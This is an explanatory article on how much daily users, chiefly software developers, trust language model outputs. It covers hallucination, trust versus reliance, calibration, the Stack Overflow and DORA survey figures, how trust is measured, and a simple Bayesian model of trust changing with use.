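# Trust in language model outputs among people who use them every day

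## What does it mean to trust a language model's output?

Researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology and software engineering study trust in the output of language models. People who use systems such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini have to decide whether to act on each answer. Many professionals now make that decision every working day, and many of them check the output before they use it. They may check because they distrust the system, or they may trust it about as much as they should and simply be taking ordinary care. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where use is heaviest and researchers have measured it best.

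### How a fluent answer can be wrong

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, from which it learns how likely each word or piece of a word is to come next, and it builds an answer one piece at a time. Further training steers its answers towards what people rate as helpful. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, traces errors first to the training objective, which rewards plausible text whether or not it is true. When a model lacks a fact, some continuations are still more likely than others, so it can still produce an answer that reads as smoothly as a correct one. Researchers call a plausible falsehood produced this way a hallucination.

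In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation is partly statistical. Nobody can work out a birthday from other birthdays, so a model has little evidence for one that appears only once in its training text. They calculated that if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know" instead. But most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank, so developers who tune a model for high scores also train it to guess.

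Newer models still have this problem. The most accurate model on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' benchmark of factual recall, is Claude Fable 5.1, which answered 68% of the questions correctly. It may have declined to answer some of the other 32% rather than answering them incorrectly.

The same request can also produce different answers. Most systems pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the program always picks the most likely word, which should produce identical text every time but often does not. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, explain that chips round the results of their arithmetic, and that the rounding depends on the order of the operations, which depends on what else the chip is processing. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026)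 measures the effect in two small, older models. At temperature zero, GPT-4o mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text. The texts at temperature zero still shared most of their words, so a different output does not necessarily mean a different answer. But because outputs vary, one good result is weaker evidence about the next than it would be with a calculator.

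### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Research on trust in machines developed around autopilots, ship navigation and factory control before language models existed, and a definition from that work is still in use. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), defined trust as a person's attitude that someone or something else will help them reach their goals when they are vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome. By this definition, a person doesn't need trust if they can see at a glance that an answer is right, or if they lose nothing when it is wrong.

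Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the output. Lee and See separate it from trust using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude (trust), the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action (reliance) if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill can also affect whether a person acts, so they write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".

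An ordinary afternoon in a software company shows the gap. A developer works on the payment system of an online shop. All the source code of that project, with its conventions and history, makes up the codebase. She asks a language model for a function that converts prices between currencies, pastes the result into the project and runs the tests, which are small programs that compare what the code does with what it should do. The tests pass. She then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others inspect before it becomes part of the project. A colleague does the code review, meaning the inspection of a change by someone other than its author, and she merges the function. (In some teams a coding agent, a language model system that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps, would do the pasting and testing too.)

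The developer has relied on the output, but she can consistently say that she does not trust the model, because she trusts the tests and the colleague instead. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, call this kind of shift "trust laundering": stronger trust in the checks around an output replaces weak trust in the output itself. How well this works depends on the quality of those checks. If the function rounds every price to two decimal places and no test covers the Japanese yen, which has no decimal places, both the tests and a hurried reviewer may miss the fault. Whether the model deserves her trust is a separate question, because trustworthiness is a property of the model and does not depend on her opinion or her decision to merge the code.

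People can also trust a system without using it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or who find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) showed the reverse pattern, relying more on AI even though they trusted human experts more. One student knew the AI made mistakes but used it a great deal anyway because nobody was there to judge the questions.

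Software research often does not clearly separate trust from trustworthiness. *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (Khati, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 5 of 18 papers on trust in language models for software work defined trust, and four of those five used Lee and See's definition. In its survey of 25 practitioners, many of them students, 60% either struggled to separate trust from trustworthiness or saw no difference.

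A deeper disagreement is over whether people can trust something and still check it. Baltes and colleagues report that philosophers often tie trust to the absence of monitoring, because someone who watches the other party closely can be disappointed but not betrayed. A widely used psychological model, which Mayer and colleagues published in 1995, treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable whether or not one can monitor the other party. One of Khati and colleagues' respondents equated trust with being comfortable sending generated code to review without first verifying it. By that definition, a colleague who checks everything does not trust the model, whatever other evidence there is. Lee and See's definition allows for someone who checks a model because they trust it only to a degree. It is more useful for studying daily users because it leaves open whether their checking comes from distrust.

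### When trust fits the system

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Lee and See drew it as a diagonal line on a chart of a person's trust against the system's capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below it. They also wanted trust to have resolution, so that a large change in capability produces a similarly large change in trust, and specificity, so that trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time. A developer whose trust lacks specificity trusts "the AI" equally with a throwaway script and a change to the customer database. Khati and colleagues' respondents distinguished between tasks. More of them trusted models to write test cases than to write the code itself, though the numbers are very small.

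A person can arrive at the right level of trust for bad reasons. Baltes and colleagues explain that philosophers therefore also ask whether trust is justified, meaning that it rests on good evidence. Someone who reads forged performance reports has evidence but ends up trusting too much. A person who guesses may reach the right level of trust by luck, but has no reason to expect the same on the next task.

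Parasuraman and Riley (1997) described the behaviour that goes with such mismatches. They distinguished ordinary use of automation from misuse, which is overreliance, and disuse, which is the neglect of automation that could have helped. They noted that disuse often results from false alarms. They used a fourth term, abuse, for designers and managers automating a job without regard to the effect on the people who still work in it. Lee and See give examples of both kinds of mismatch. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

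*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines reliance on AI advice decision by decision: over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. These are easy to count in an experiment, but the definition can mislead at work. Suppose a model is right 98 times in 100 on some kind of request, a check takes five minutes, and an error takes one minute to repair. A user who accepts all 100 outputs unchecked loses two minutes to repairing errors, while checking them all would have taken more than eight hours. It would be odd to call that over-reliance. If each error instead shuts down the shop for a day, accepting every output unchecked is clearly over-reliance. The broader definition, acting on outputs more than their reliability warrants, handles both cases, but someone has to know the reliability and the stakes to apply it.

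Lowering trust does not always help either. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people who ask language models health questions, notes that lowering trust can drive people away from a system altogether without improving their decisions when they do use it.

### How researchers measure trust

The easiest way to measure trust is with a single survey question, such as how far the respondent trusts the accuracy of AI tools. Large surveys can repeat the question year after year, so it is the main source for trends. Its weakness follows from Lee and See's point about specificity. One answer has to cover every task, so the results group together respondents who average over different tasks or mean different things by "trust". Among the 25 practitioners in Khati and colleagues' study, 96% thought that several questions would capture trust better than one.

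Psychologists build trust scales from several statements. In *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) tested a recent scale, the Trust-In-LLMs Index, on 1,000 people in the United States. Its six statements separate an emotional side of trust (closeness) from a reasoned one, which they call reliance, although the scale still measures an attitude. Answers to the statement "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine" suggested that people may have responded to the first half and ignored the second. A professional who uses a model daily and checks its work could fully agree with the whole statement, and the scale would count that as high trust.

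Tool vendors have a third source, the record of which suggestions developers accept. Some software research, including some by employees of companies that sell these tools, has treated a high acceptance rate as trust. Baltes and colleagues object that this equates an attitude with a behaviour and ignores deadlines, the task and the consequences of a mistake. Acceptance rates also don't measure calibration. Suppose two developers each receive 100 suggestions, of which 30 are good. They have the same acceptance rate if one accepts the 30 good ones and the other accepts 15 good and 15 bad ones. Baltes and colleagues do allow that acceptance can serve as a proxy when researchers compare, for example, two ways of presenting the same suggestions.

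Conversations and coding agents make observation even harder. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a long exchange has no single moment when the user accepts the output, and suggests measuring how much of it the user adopts over a session. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) says that conversation logs record what users write next but show little of their beliefs or later decisions. For example, if a developer stops replying, the log may not show whether they accepted the code or deleted it.

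As expected, self-reported and behavioural measures of trust disagree. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes an experiment in which people took a position on an expert recommendation, talked with an AI system and then decided again. Between 38% and 44% moved from approving the recommendation to rejecting it. Of the several kinds of trust that participants reported, only trust in the system's competence predicted such a shift, and that effect was modest and close to the usual threshold of significance. Questionnaires also miss the vulnerability involved in relying on a model, since, as Baltes and colleagues observe, nobody is vulnerable to a language model while filling in a form. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, so experimental findings may not carry over to people who use a model all day in a job they know well.

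### Two kinds of experience

"Experienced developers" can mean people of any rank who use language models daily or nearly so, or people with many years in software development, who may be new to language models. The two kinds of experience could plausibly affect trust in different ways. Frequent users have seen a model give both good and bad answers, while senior professionals have the skill to spot a bad answer and remember the consequences of such mistakes.

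Khati and colleagues recorded how long their 25 respondents had worked in software engineering and how long they had used language models. 44% had more than five years in software engineering, but only 16% had three to five years with language models. Respondents who had used the models longer gave more weight to a tool's reputation and to endorsements from other users. Years in software engineering were not significantly related to either. The sample is too small to settle much, and years of experience with a tool don't show whether someone uses it daily.

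Older research also mixes the two. Lee and See cite a finding that pilots, who were accustomed to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. But pilots also differ from students in training and profession, so the comparison cannot show whether familiarity with automation made the difference.

Trust questionnaires can add to the confusion by counting familiarity as trust. The one in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) has twelve statements that people rate from 1 to 7, including "I can trust the system" and "I am familiar with the system". If a researcher averages all twelve, a user whose familiarity rating rises from 1 to 7 through daily use gains half a point of "trust", even if nothing else in their attitude has changed.

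## How much do developers who use these tools every day trust them?

Most developers who use AI tools every day seem to trust them only within limits. The exact share is uncertain because the large annual surveys combine daily and occasional users when they report trust. Most of the numbers come from two organisations. Since 2011, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, has run an annual survey of people who write code. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveys people who build and run software.

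### Trust with conditions attached

Stack Overflow's latest survey (2026) received 30,903 responses from 169 countries, and 14,304 respondents answered a question about how much they trust "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their workflow. Almost half (48.0%) chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Another 16.3% trust it for many tasks but not for important work decisions, and 16.3% trust it for low-risk tasks only. Fewer respondents (12.3%) do not trust it for most work tasks, and 6.6% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions. Only 74 people were unsure or did not use AI, so almost all of these answers come from users.

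Each respondent picked one answer, but some options were about how easy the output is to check and others about how much depends on it. A developer who insists on both conditions had to leave one out, so more than 16.3% may restrict AI to low-risk work.

The most popular answer is also the hardest to interpret. By Lee and See's definition, a developer who can easily verify an output needs very little trust to act on it. The answer doesn't show what the same developer does when checking is difficult. Some may spend an hour checking, some may write the code themselves, and some may accept the output unchecked.

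*The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports that 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents use them daily. Stack Overflow compares daily users with everyone else on how favourably they view AI, but not on how much they trust it.

The published numbers limit how many daily users could have given each answer. Suppose 73% of the people who answered the trust question, about 10,400, use AI daily. Even if all 949 people who trust it with important decisions were daily users, they would be only 9% of that group. By the same reasoning, at most 17% of daily users distrust AI for most work tasks. At least seven in ten would therefore have chosen one of the three conditional answers in between. If only half of the respondents were daily users, the two maximums would rise to 13% and 25%, and most daily users would still have chosen a conditional answer.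 The limits on each conditional answer are much looser. With 73% daily users, the share of them who trust output when they can easily verify it could be anywhere from 29% to 66%.

### Trust did not jump from 31% to 87%

Stack Overflow presents the 2026 result as a huge increase, because more than 87% of respondents had "some level of trust" in AI's output, compared with 31% the year before. The 87% combines four answers and covers everyone except the people who do not trust AI for most work tasks and the 74 who were unsure or did not use it.

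The earlier question asked instead about the accuracy of the output, on a five-point scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 43.0% of 37,302 respondents trusted the accuracy of AI output, 30.4% distrusted it and 26.6% did neither. In the 2025 survey, 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, including 3% who trusted it highly, according to the survey's page on AI as quoted in Waters's *Developers Lean on AI More, But Report Growing Doubts About Accuracy*.

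A developer who uses a model all day and checks every function it writes might have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025. In 2026, with the same attitude, her best option is "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", and Stack Overflow counts her among the 87%. If only the two answers that begin with trust "for many tasks" count as trust, the 2026 figure is 23%, ten points below the 33% of 2025. The 2025 and 2026 figures therefore do not form a trend, because the same 2026 answers can produce a steep rise or a clear fall, depending on which ones the analyst counts as trust.

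The 31% does not match the 33% on the 2025 results page. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) gives 31% as the share of developers who *distrusted* AI output in 2024. Stack Overflow may have used the wrong number, or it may have recalculated the 2025 result for a different group.

Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives a third figure for trust in 2025, 29%, down from 40% in previous years. Both numbers most likely leave out the respondents who trust AI most. In the 2024 table, 40.3% of respondents chose "somewhat trust" and another 2.7% chose "highly trust". For 2025, subtracting the 3% who trusted AI highly from the total of 33% leaves about 30%, which is within rounding of 29%. With both groups included, trust fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, as Rowe (2025) reported in *Survey*.

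### How much the wording matters

Different questions can produce very different levels of distrust within a single survey. In 2024, 30% of Stack Overflow's respondents said on the five-point scale that they distrusted the accuracy of AI output. When another question asked what challenges their company or team faced in using AI tools, 66% ticked distrust of the output. These results are compatible, because someone can trust a tool moderately and still see distrust as a problem on the team, and ticking a box takes less conviction than calling oneself distrustful.

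Summaries can change the meaning further. In 2025 Stack Overflow asked developers to imagine a future in which AI can do most coding tasks, and to say when they would still ask another person for help. Waters reports that the top answer, at 75%, was "When I don't trust AI's answers". That answer describes what developers would do when they don't trust the AI, but in its press release Stack Overflow wrote that three quarters of users "don't trust AI answers".

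In the same survey, an even higher share, 87%, agreed that they were concerned about the accuracy of information from AI agents. The share with "some level of trust" in 2026 is coincidentally also 87%. A careful user could reasonably report both.

The highest figure comes from Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, which found that 96% of developers "don't fully trust" AI-generated code to be functionally correct. Its sample is closer than most to developers who use these tools every day. According to Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), all respondents had used AI at work, and 72% of those who had tried it used it daily. But "fully" is a very high standard, and many developers would not fully trust a colleague's code either, which is one reason teams review code. The 96% therefore includes both people who reject most AI output and people who accept nearly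 all of it after a quick look. The figure is still consistent with the small share who trusted AI with important decisions in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey.

### Google's surveys show distrust falling

DORA asks people to rate their trust on a scale from "not at all" to "a great deal". In DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024), 39.2% of respondents had little or no trust in AI. *DORA Report Preview* (DeBellis and Storer, 2024) reports that 24% trusted AI-generated code "a lot" or "a great deal". About 3,000 people took part that year (Crouse, 2024, *AI and Platform Engineering Are Transforming DevOps, Finds Google’s DORA Report*).

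A year later DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 people, 90% of whom used AI at work. Salva (2025), in *How are developers using AI?*, reported that 30% had little or no trust in it (23% trusted it a little and 7% not at all). High trust was unchanged at 24%, with 20% trusting it a lot and 4% a great deal. The share with little or no trust fell, while the share who trusted it "somewhat" grew from at most 37% to about 46%.

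These appear to be DORA's latest figures on trust, since Harvey (2026) still presented the 2025 research in *AI is an Amplifier*, a talk at the QCon conference in London.

DORA's results also help interpret the 87% from Stack Overflow. *How AI is Reshaping Software Development*, a summary of the 2024 report, says about 88% of respondents had some level of trust, counting everyone who did not answer "not at all". The same count for 2025 gives 93%. By this generous definition, nearly all respondents already trusted AI in 2024, even though DORA warned that year that trust was low.

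| Survey | What respondents rated | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, 2024 | Accuracy of AI output | 30% distrust it | 43% trust it |
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | Accuracy of AI output | 46% distrust it | 33% trust it |
| Stack Overflow, 2026 | Output from AI tools or agents | 12% do not trust it for most work tasks | 23% trust it for many tasks |
| DORA, 2024 | Quality of AI-generated code | 39% trust it a little or not at all | 24% trust it a lot or a great deal |
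| DORA, 2025 | Quality of AI-generated output at work | 30% trust it a little or not at all | 24% trust it a lot or a great deal |

### Why the two surveys moved in opposite directions

Between 2024 and 2025, distrust rose by about 15 points in Stack Overflow's survey, while the share of respondents with little or no trust fell by 9 points in DORA's. Timing does not explain the difference. Stack Overflow collected its 2025 answers between 29 May and 23 June. DORA told respondents that ChatGPT had come out about 30 months earlier, in November 2022, which places its questionnaire at around the same time.

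A more likely cause is that DORA changed its question. In 2024, it asked about the quality of output from "AI-generated code" in development work (*Survey Questions*, 2024). In 2025, it asked about "AI-generated output at work", which also covers meeting notes, emails and document summaries (*Survey Questions*, 2025). A developer who was wary of generated code in both years could have given a higher rating in 2025 because the model writes decent emails. Google Cloud (2025) still described the 30% as having little or no trust in generated code.

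The scales also measure different things. Trusting AI only a little is a milder position than distrusting it, so someone who trusts it "a little" on DORA's scale could reasonably choose "somewhat trust", "somewhat distrust" or the neutral answer on Stack Overflow's. Quality also differs from accuracy, so someone who finds that generated code has become tidier but has been misled by it more often could raise their rating for quality and lower their rating for accuracy.

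Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) attributes some of the drop in trust among people learning to code to a neutral survey option that it says was new in 2025. That explanation cannot be right as stated, because the 2024 results already include the answer "Neither trust nor distrust".

The surveys may also differ in who answered. DORA's questionnaire lists product managers, designers, sales staff and senior executives among the possible respondents, and people who review little code may have fewer reasons to doubt it. In 2024, about 37,600 people answered Stack Overflow's trust question, almost the same number as said they currently used AI tools, so Stack Overflow probably asked only users. If non-users also answered in 2025, part of that year's rise in distrust came from people who had decided against the tools.

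The published totals do not show how much each of these differences contributed. The change in DORA's wording alone makes its apparent improvement doubtful, especially since the share reporting high trust did not change. The decline in trust in Stack Overflow's survey from 2024 to 2025 is better evidence of a real change because the question was more consistent, though the change may be smaller than the headline figure suggests.

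### What the surveys reveal about frequency of use

Neither organisation follows the same people from year to year, so a falling average does not show that individuals lost trust as they used AI more. Rowe drew that conclusion in 2025, writing that developers trust AI less "as their experience with it grows", but the figures are also consistent with the opposite. In 2025, 47% of Stack Overflow's respondents used AI daily and 33% trusted its accuracy. From those totals alone, the share of daily users who trusted it could be anywhere from zero, if none of the people who trusted it were daily users, to 70%, if all of them were, though both extremes are implausible.

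DORA's 2024 report concludes that developers who trust generative AI use it more. This is a correlation, and it could arise because trust leads people to use AI, because use leads them to trust it, or because people whose work suits AI do both. DORA's *Impact of Generative AI in Software Development* (2025) goes further and states that trust increases as developers gain exposure to the tools. That claim draws on several studies at Google, some of which use a different measure. In one analysis of Google's logs, for example, the researchers counted developers who frequently accepted code suggestions as trusting the tool, which is the shortcut that Baltes and colleagues criticise.

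We can also learn little from a correlation about the level of trust. Daily users may trust AI more than occasional users and still trust it only somewhat. DORA's 2025 figures suggest this is the case. The median respondent spent two hours a day working with AI, so at least half spent that long or longer. Even if everyone with high trust were in this group, they would make up no more than 48% of it. The rest, at least a slight majority, trusted AI somewhat, a little or not at all.

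The Solidity project, which maintains a programming language for contracts that run on blockchains, ran a smaller survey of 1,095 developers in 2025. It found that 88% used AI tools at least monthly and 45% expressed distrust of the output. At least 33% of respondents must therefore have done both, so regular use and distrust often coexist in this group. However, monthly use is much less frequent than daily use, so these figures do not establish how much daily users trust the tools. Solidity developers may also be warier than most because faults in this kind of software can be expensive.

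Stack Overflow's published trust figures for 2025 and 2026 do not isolate daily users, but anyone with a spreadsheet can tabulate trust against frequency of use from the anonymised individual answers it releases. These answers are available for both years, and Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) uses the 2026 set to calculate how many professional developers use AI. A table from the 2026 data would be more useful, because that year's answer options distinguish people who trust AI when they can check it from people who trust it only when little is at stake.

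### Who answers these surveys

Stack Overflow's 14,304 respondents chose to take a survey that is open to everybody, so they are not a random sample of the world's developers. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow advertises the survey mostly on its own channels, where frequent visitors are more likely to see it. In *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open for human developers only* (2026), the company also asked participants to spread the word on whatever platform people use. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of less than one percentage point, but a large sample doesn't correct for differences between people who respond to such an invitation and people who ignore it.

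That difference could push the results either way. Stack Overflow found that 64% of people now visit the site less for simple questions. Developers who get good answers from a chatbot may have stopped visiting and may never see the invitation, so the survey would understate trust. But the questionnaire has 103 questions, many of them about AI, and developers who are tired of AI may quit before they reach the one on trust, which would make the survey overstate it. Fewer than half of the 2026 respondents answered the trust question.

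The sample also changes from year to year. It shrank from about 65,000 people in 2024 to 49,000 in 2025 and 31,000 in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who work alone as freelancers or sole proprietors rose from 3.9% to 10.5%. Changes in the mix of countries could matter even more, because trust varies widely between them. In 2025, Stack Overflow found that 56% of developers in India trusted AI tools, compared with 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany. If Indian developers replaced German ones in a tenth of the sample, overall trust would rise by more than three points even if nobody's opinion changed.

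Some organisations try to correct for this. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, weights the responses to its developer survey. In 2025 it multiplied the share of one over-represented group by 0.9 (JetBrains, 2025). But weights can only adjust for characteristics that the organisers record, so they cannot correct for how annoyed people were with their coding assistant when they were invited to take the survey.

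## Does trust grow with use?

People who use language models more often usually report trusting them more. Researchers who followed the same people for days or weeks found smaller changes, in both directions. The most likely reason is that people learn through use roughly how reliable a model is, which raises trust among those who expected little and lowers it among those who expected too much.

### Frequent users report more trust

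Stack Overflow's main results for 2025 do not report trust separately for daily users, but the company later published part of that breakdown. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users trusted AI in the 2025 survey, compared with 30% of weekly users. Daily users made up 47% of respondents, and 33% of all respondents trusted AI, so only about one in five of those who were not daily users did. Trust was strongly linked to use, but slightly more than half of daily users did not say that they trusted AI.

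The 2026 results follow the same pattern, although they measure liking rather than trust. A developer can like a tool because it saves her typing and still read every line it produces. Stack Overflow found that 71% of daily users viewed AI favourably, compared with 62% of all respondents. The 62% includes the daily users, so the gap between them and everyone else is larger than nine points. If 73% of the people who answered use AI daily, only about 38% of the others viewed it favourably.

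For *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), Bouyzourn and Birch surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two thirds of them in computer science. The 75 who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust in it at 3.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.85 for the 40 who used it less. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT less (3.06) than those who did not or were unsure (3.35), though the difference was barely statistically significant. How familiar students felt with language models made no difference. In a statistical model that included all three factors, frequent use was still associated with higher trust and understanding with lower trust. Regular use probably teaches people something about how the models work, so it could both raise and lower their trust.

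Frequent use goes with higher trust among the general public too. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 about their trust in chatbots on topics such as health, elections and legal matters. On every topic, using a chatbot at least once a week predicted trust better than age, gender, education or political views. They describe these regular users as 3.27 to 4.54 times more likely to trust the information, but these figures are odds ratios, which exaggerate a difference when most people give the same answer. About 68% of the sample were regular users, and about 67% of respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat on health. Given those totals, an odds ratio of 4 would mean that roughly 77% of regular users and 46% of the others trusted them. Regular users would be about 1.7 times as likely to trust a chatbot, which is still a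 large difference. The respondents came from an online survey platform and were rating general information, not work they would have to answer for.

*Fostering developers' trust in generative artificial intelligence* (Storer, DeBellis and colleagues, 2024) makes DORA's claim that exposure builds trust, but gives no figures for it. It also reports that developers trust AI more when they work in their preferred programming language, probably because they can better judge and correct its output. If so, knowing the language would build trust, and time spent with the AI might add little.

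Two comparisons among professional developers found little or no link between use and trust. In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) surveyed 228 engineers at a large software company about AI coding tools such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a developer types. Few had adopted Copilot yet. Among those with at least a couple of weeks' experience, 86% found such tools useful, compared with 44% of the rest. But only about 20% of each group trusted the code, and most in both groups were neutral.

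Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners to rate their initial trust in pull requests written by people and in pull requests written by AI. The trust gap, the first rating minus the second, was slightly smaller among reviewers who had seen more AI-written pull requests (rank correlation rho = -0.13, p = .05). Exposure accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the ranks, and the gap did not differ significantly between groups with different amounts of exposure (p = .32). The median gap was one step on the scale in every group, even though about half of all respondents had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests.

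### Who keeps using the tools

None of these comparisons can show that use causes trust, because people choose how much to use a model. Suppose 100 developers try a coding assistant, half of them trust it, and nobody changes their mind. Within a month, 40 of the doubters stop using it. Of the 60 remaining users, 50 (83%) trust it, while none of the 40 who left do. A survey at that point would show a very strong link between use and trust, even though using the assistant changed nobody's opinion.

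Some of this selection happens before people try a tool. Butler and colleagues asked engineers who had heard of Copilot but barely used it why they hadn't used it more. In 12% of answers, the engineers said they did not expect it to work well. Many others gave reasons unrelated to trust. Being too busy was the most common reason overall, at 17%, and another 10% of answers mentioned technical problems such as installation errors.

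The UK survey contains another sign of selection. On a 100-point scale from "more harms than benefits" to "more benefits than harms", regular users of chatbots scored almost 19 points higher than other people of similar age, gender, education and politics. Getting good answers to everyday questions could explain part of that difference. But people's views of what chatbots will do to society also depend on many other things, so the regular users probably differed from the others before they started using chatbots.

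Selection can also make trust appear to fall with use. Like Rowe, Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (2026) concludes from the yearly averages that developers trust AI less the more they use it, even though in 2025 daily users trusted it more than weekly users did.

Trust among users may have fallen partly because people who started using AI later were more sceptical. In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share of developers who use AI tools rose from 62% in 2024 to 79% in 2025, while the share of those users who trusted its accuracy fell from 43% to 33%. Out of every 100 developers, about 27 used AI and trusted it in 2024. If all 27 kept their trust and none of the 17 newcomers trusted AI, the share of users who trusted it would drop to 34% (27 out of 79). Some newcomers probably did trust it, and if a fifth of them did, the share would drop only to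 38%. Even then, newcomers could account for about half of the decline without any existing user losing trust.

### What happened to the same people over time

Random assignment avoids self-selection because the researchers decide who uses the tool. Butler and colleagues randomly told engineers who had not used Copilot before either to start using it or to avoid AI coding tools for three weeks. They analysed 35 people who used Copilot and 29 who did not. On a five-point scale, the Copilot group's agreement that they liked using AI coding tools rose from 2.72 to 3.61, and their agreement that the tools were useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Their belief that the tools generate correct code rose from 2.71 to 3.0, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Their trust did not change significantly.

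This trial is the best evidence that people can come to enjoy a tool without trusting it much more. It is weaker evidence that trust stayed the same, because a modest rise could easily go undetected with only 35 people. About a quarter of each group did not follow the instructions, and leaving them out partly undoes the random assignment. The trial was also short, at three weeks, especially as many engineers spent days in meetings or on other work and wrote little code.

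*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) measured trust three times in 71 computer science students at the University of California San Diego, about half of whom had never used Copilot. The students filled in a questionnaire before and after a lecture in which the instructor explained how language models work, showed Copilot giving right and wrong answers, and let them try it on a small task. Over the next 10 days, each student used Copilot to add a feature to an existing program of about 23,500 lines, then filled in the questionnaire a third time.

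| How students' trust in Copilot changed | Rose | Stayed the same | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the lecture | 49.3% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| During the 10-day project | 39.4% | 23.9% | 36.6% |

A chi-square test for trend, which checks whether answers shifted in one direction between the two occasions, gave p = 0.03. This value is only a rough guide because the test normally assumes that different people answered each time. Of the 35 students whose trust rose during the lecture, 17 reported another rise during the project and 14 reported a fall.

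Average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose from 2.96 to 3.08 to 3.15 out of 5, and neither increase was significant. More than a third of the students lost some trust during the project, but slightly more gained trust, so the average rose only a little.

The students became much more confident that they could predict what Copilot would do, while their trust in it barely changed. Agreement with "I know what will happen the next time I use GitHub Copilot" rose from 2.59 before the lecture to 3.83 after the project, with most of the rise during the lecture. The study had no comparison group, and the lecture may have raised trust for reasons that have little to do with use, since an instructor who presents a tool in class also lends it some authority.

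Students interviewed by Bouyzourn and Birch also described both losing and gaining trust. One began to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, then looked up its references and found they did not exist. Another checked its answers, found them "accurate or close enough", and came to trust it more than at the start, though not fully for important tasks.

### What 200 answers teach an optimist and a sceptic

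A simple model of learning can explain why trust rises for some people and falls for others. Suppose two developers start using the same language model, which answers 85% of their questions correctly. One has heard great things about it and expects 95%, while the other expects 50%.

Statisticians often describe this kind of belief with a Beta distribution. Beta(*a*, *b*) represents the belief of someone who starts as if they had already seen *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones, and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The optimist starts at Beta(19, 1), with a mean of 95%, and the sceptic at Beta(10, 10), with a mean of 50%. Each right answer then adds one to *a*, and each wrong answer adds one to *b*.

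Over the next few weeks, each developer sees 200 answers, 170 right and 30 wrong. The optimist's belief is now Beta(189, 31), with a mean of 189/220, or about 86%. The sceptic's is Beta(180, 40), with a mean of 180/220, or about 82%. Under each developer's belief, the true rate has a 95% probability of being within the range shown in the table.

| | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate at the start | 95% (82% to almost 100%) | 50% (29% to 71%) |
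| Estimate after 200 answers | 86% (81% to 90%) | 82% (76% to 87%) |
| Change | down 9 points | up 32 points |

The two developers' estimates differed by 45 points at first and now differ by 4. Each developer's starting belief had the same weight as 20 answers, so the 200 real answers count ten times as much. Use has made both developers more certain and brought their estimates closer to the true rate of 85%, lowering one and raising the other.

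Whether a team's average estimate rises or falls therefore depends on what its members expected, even when teams use the same model and see it make the same number of mistakes. The average rises from 72.5% to about 84% in a team with equal numbers of optimists and sceptics, but falls from 90.5% to 85.5% in a team with nine optimists and one sceptic. A researcher who followed only one of these teams could conclude that use builds trust or that it reduces trust, depending on the team.

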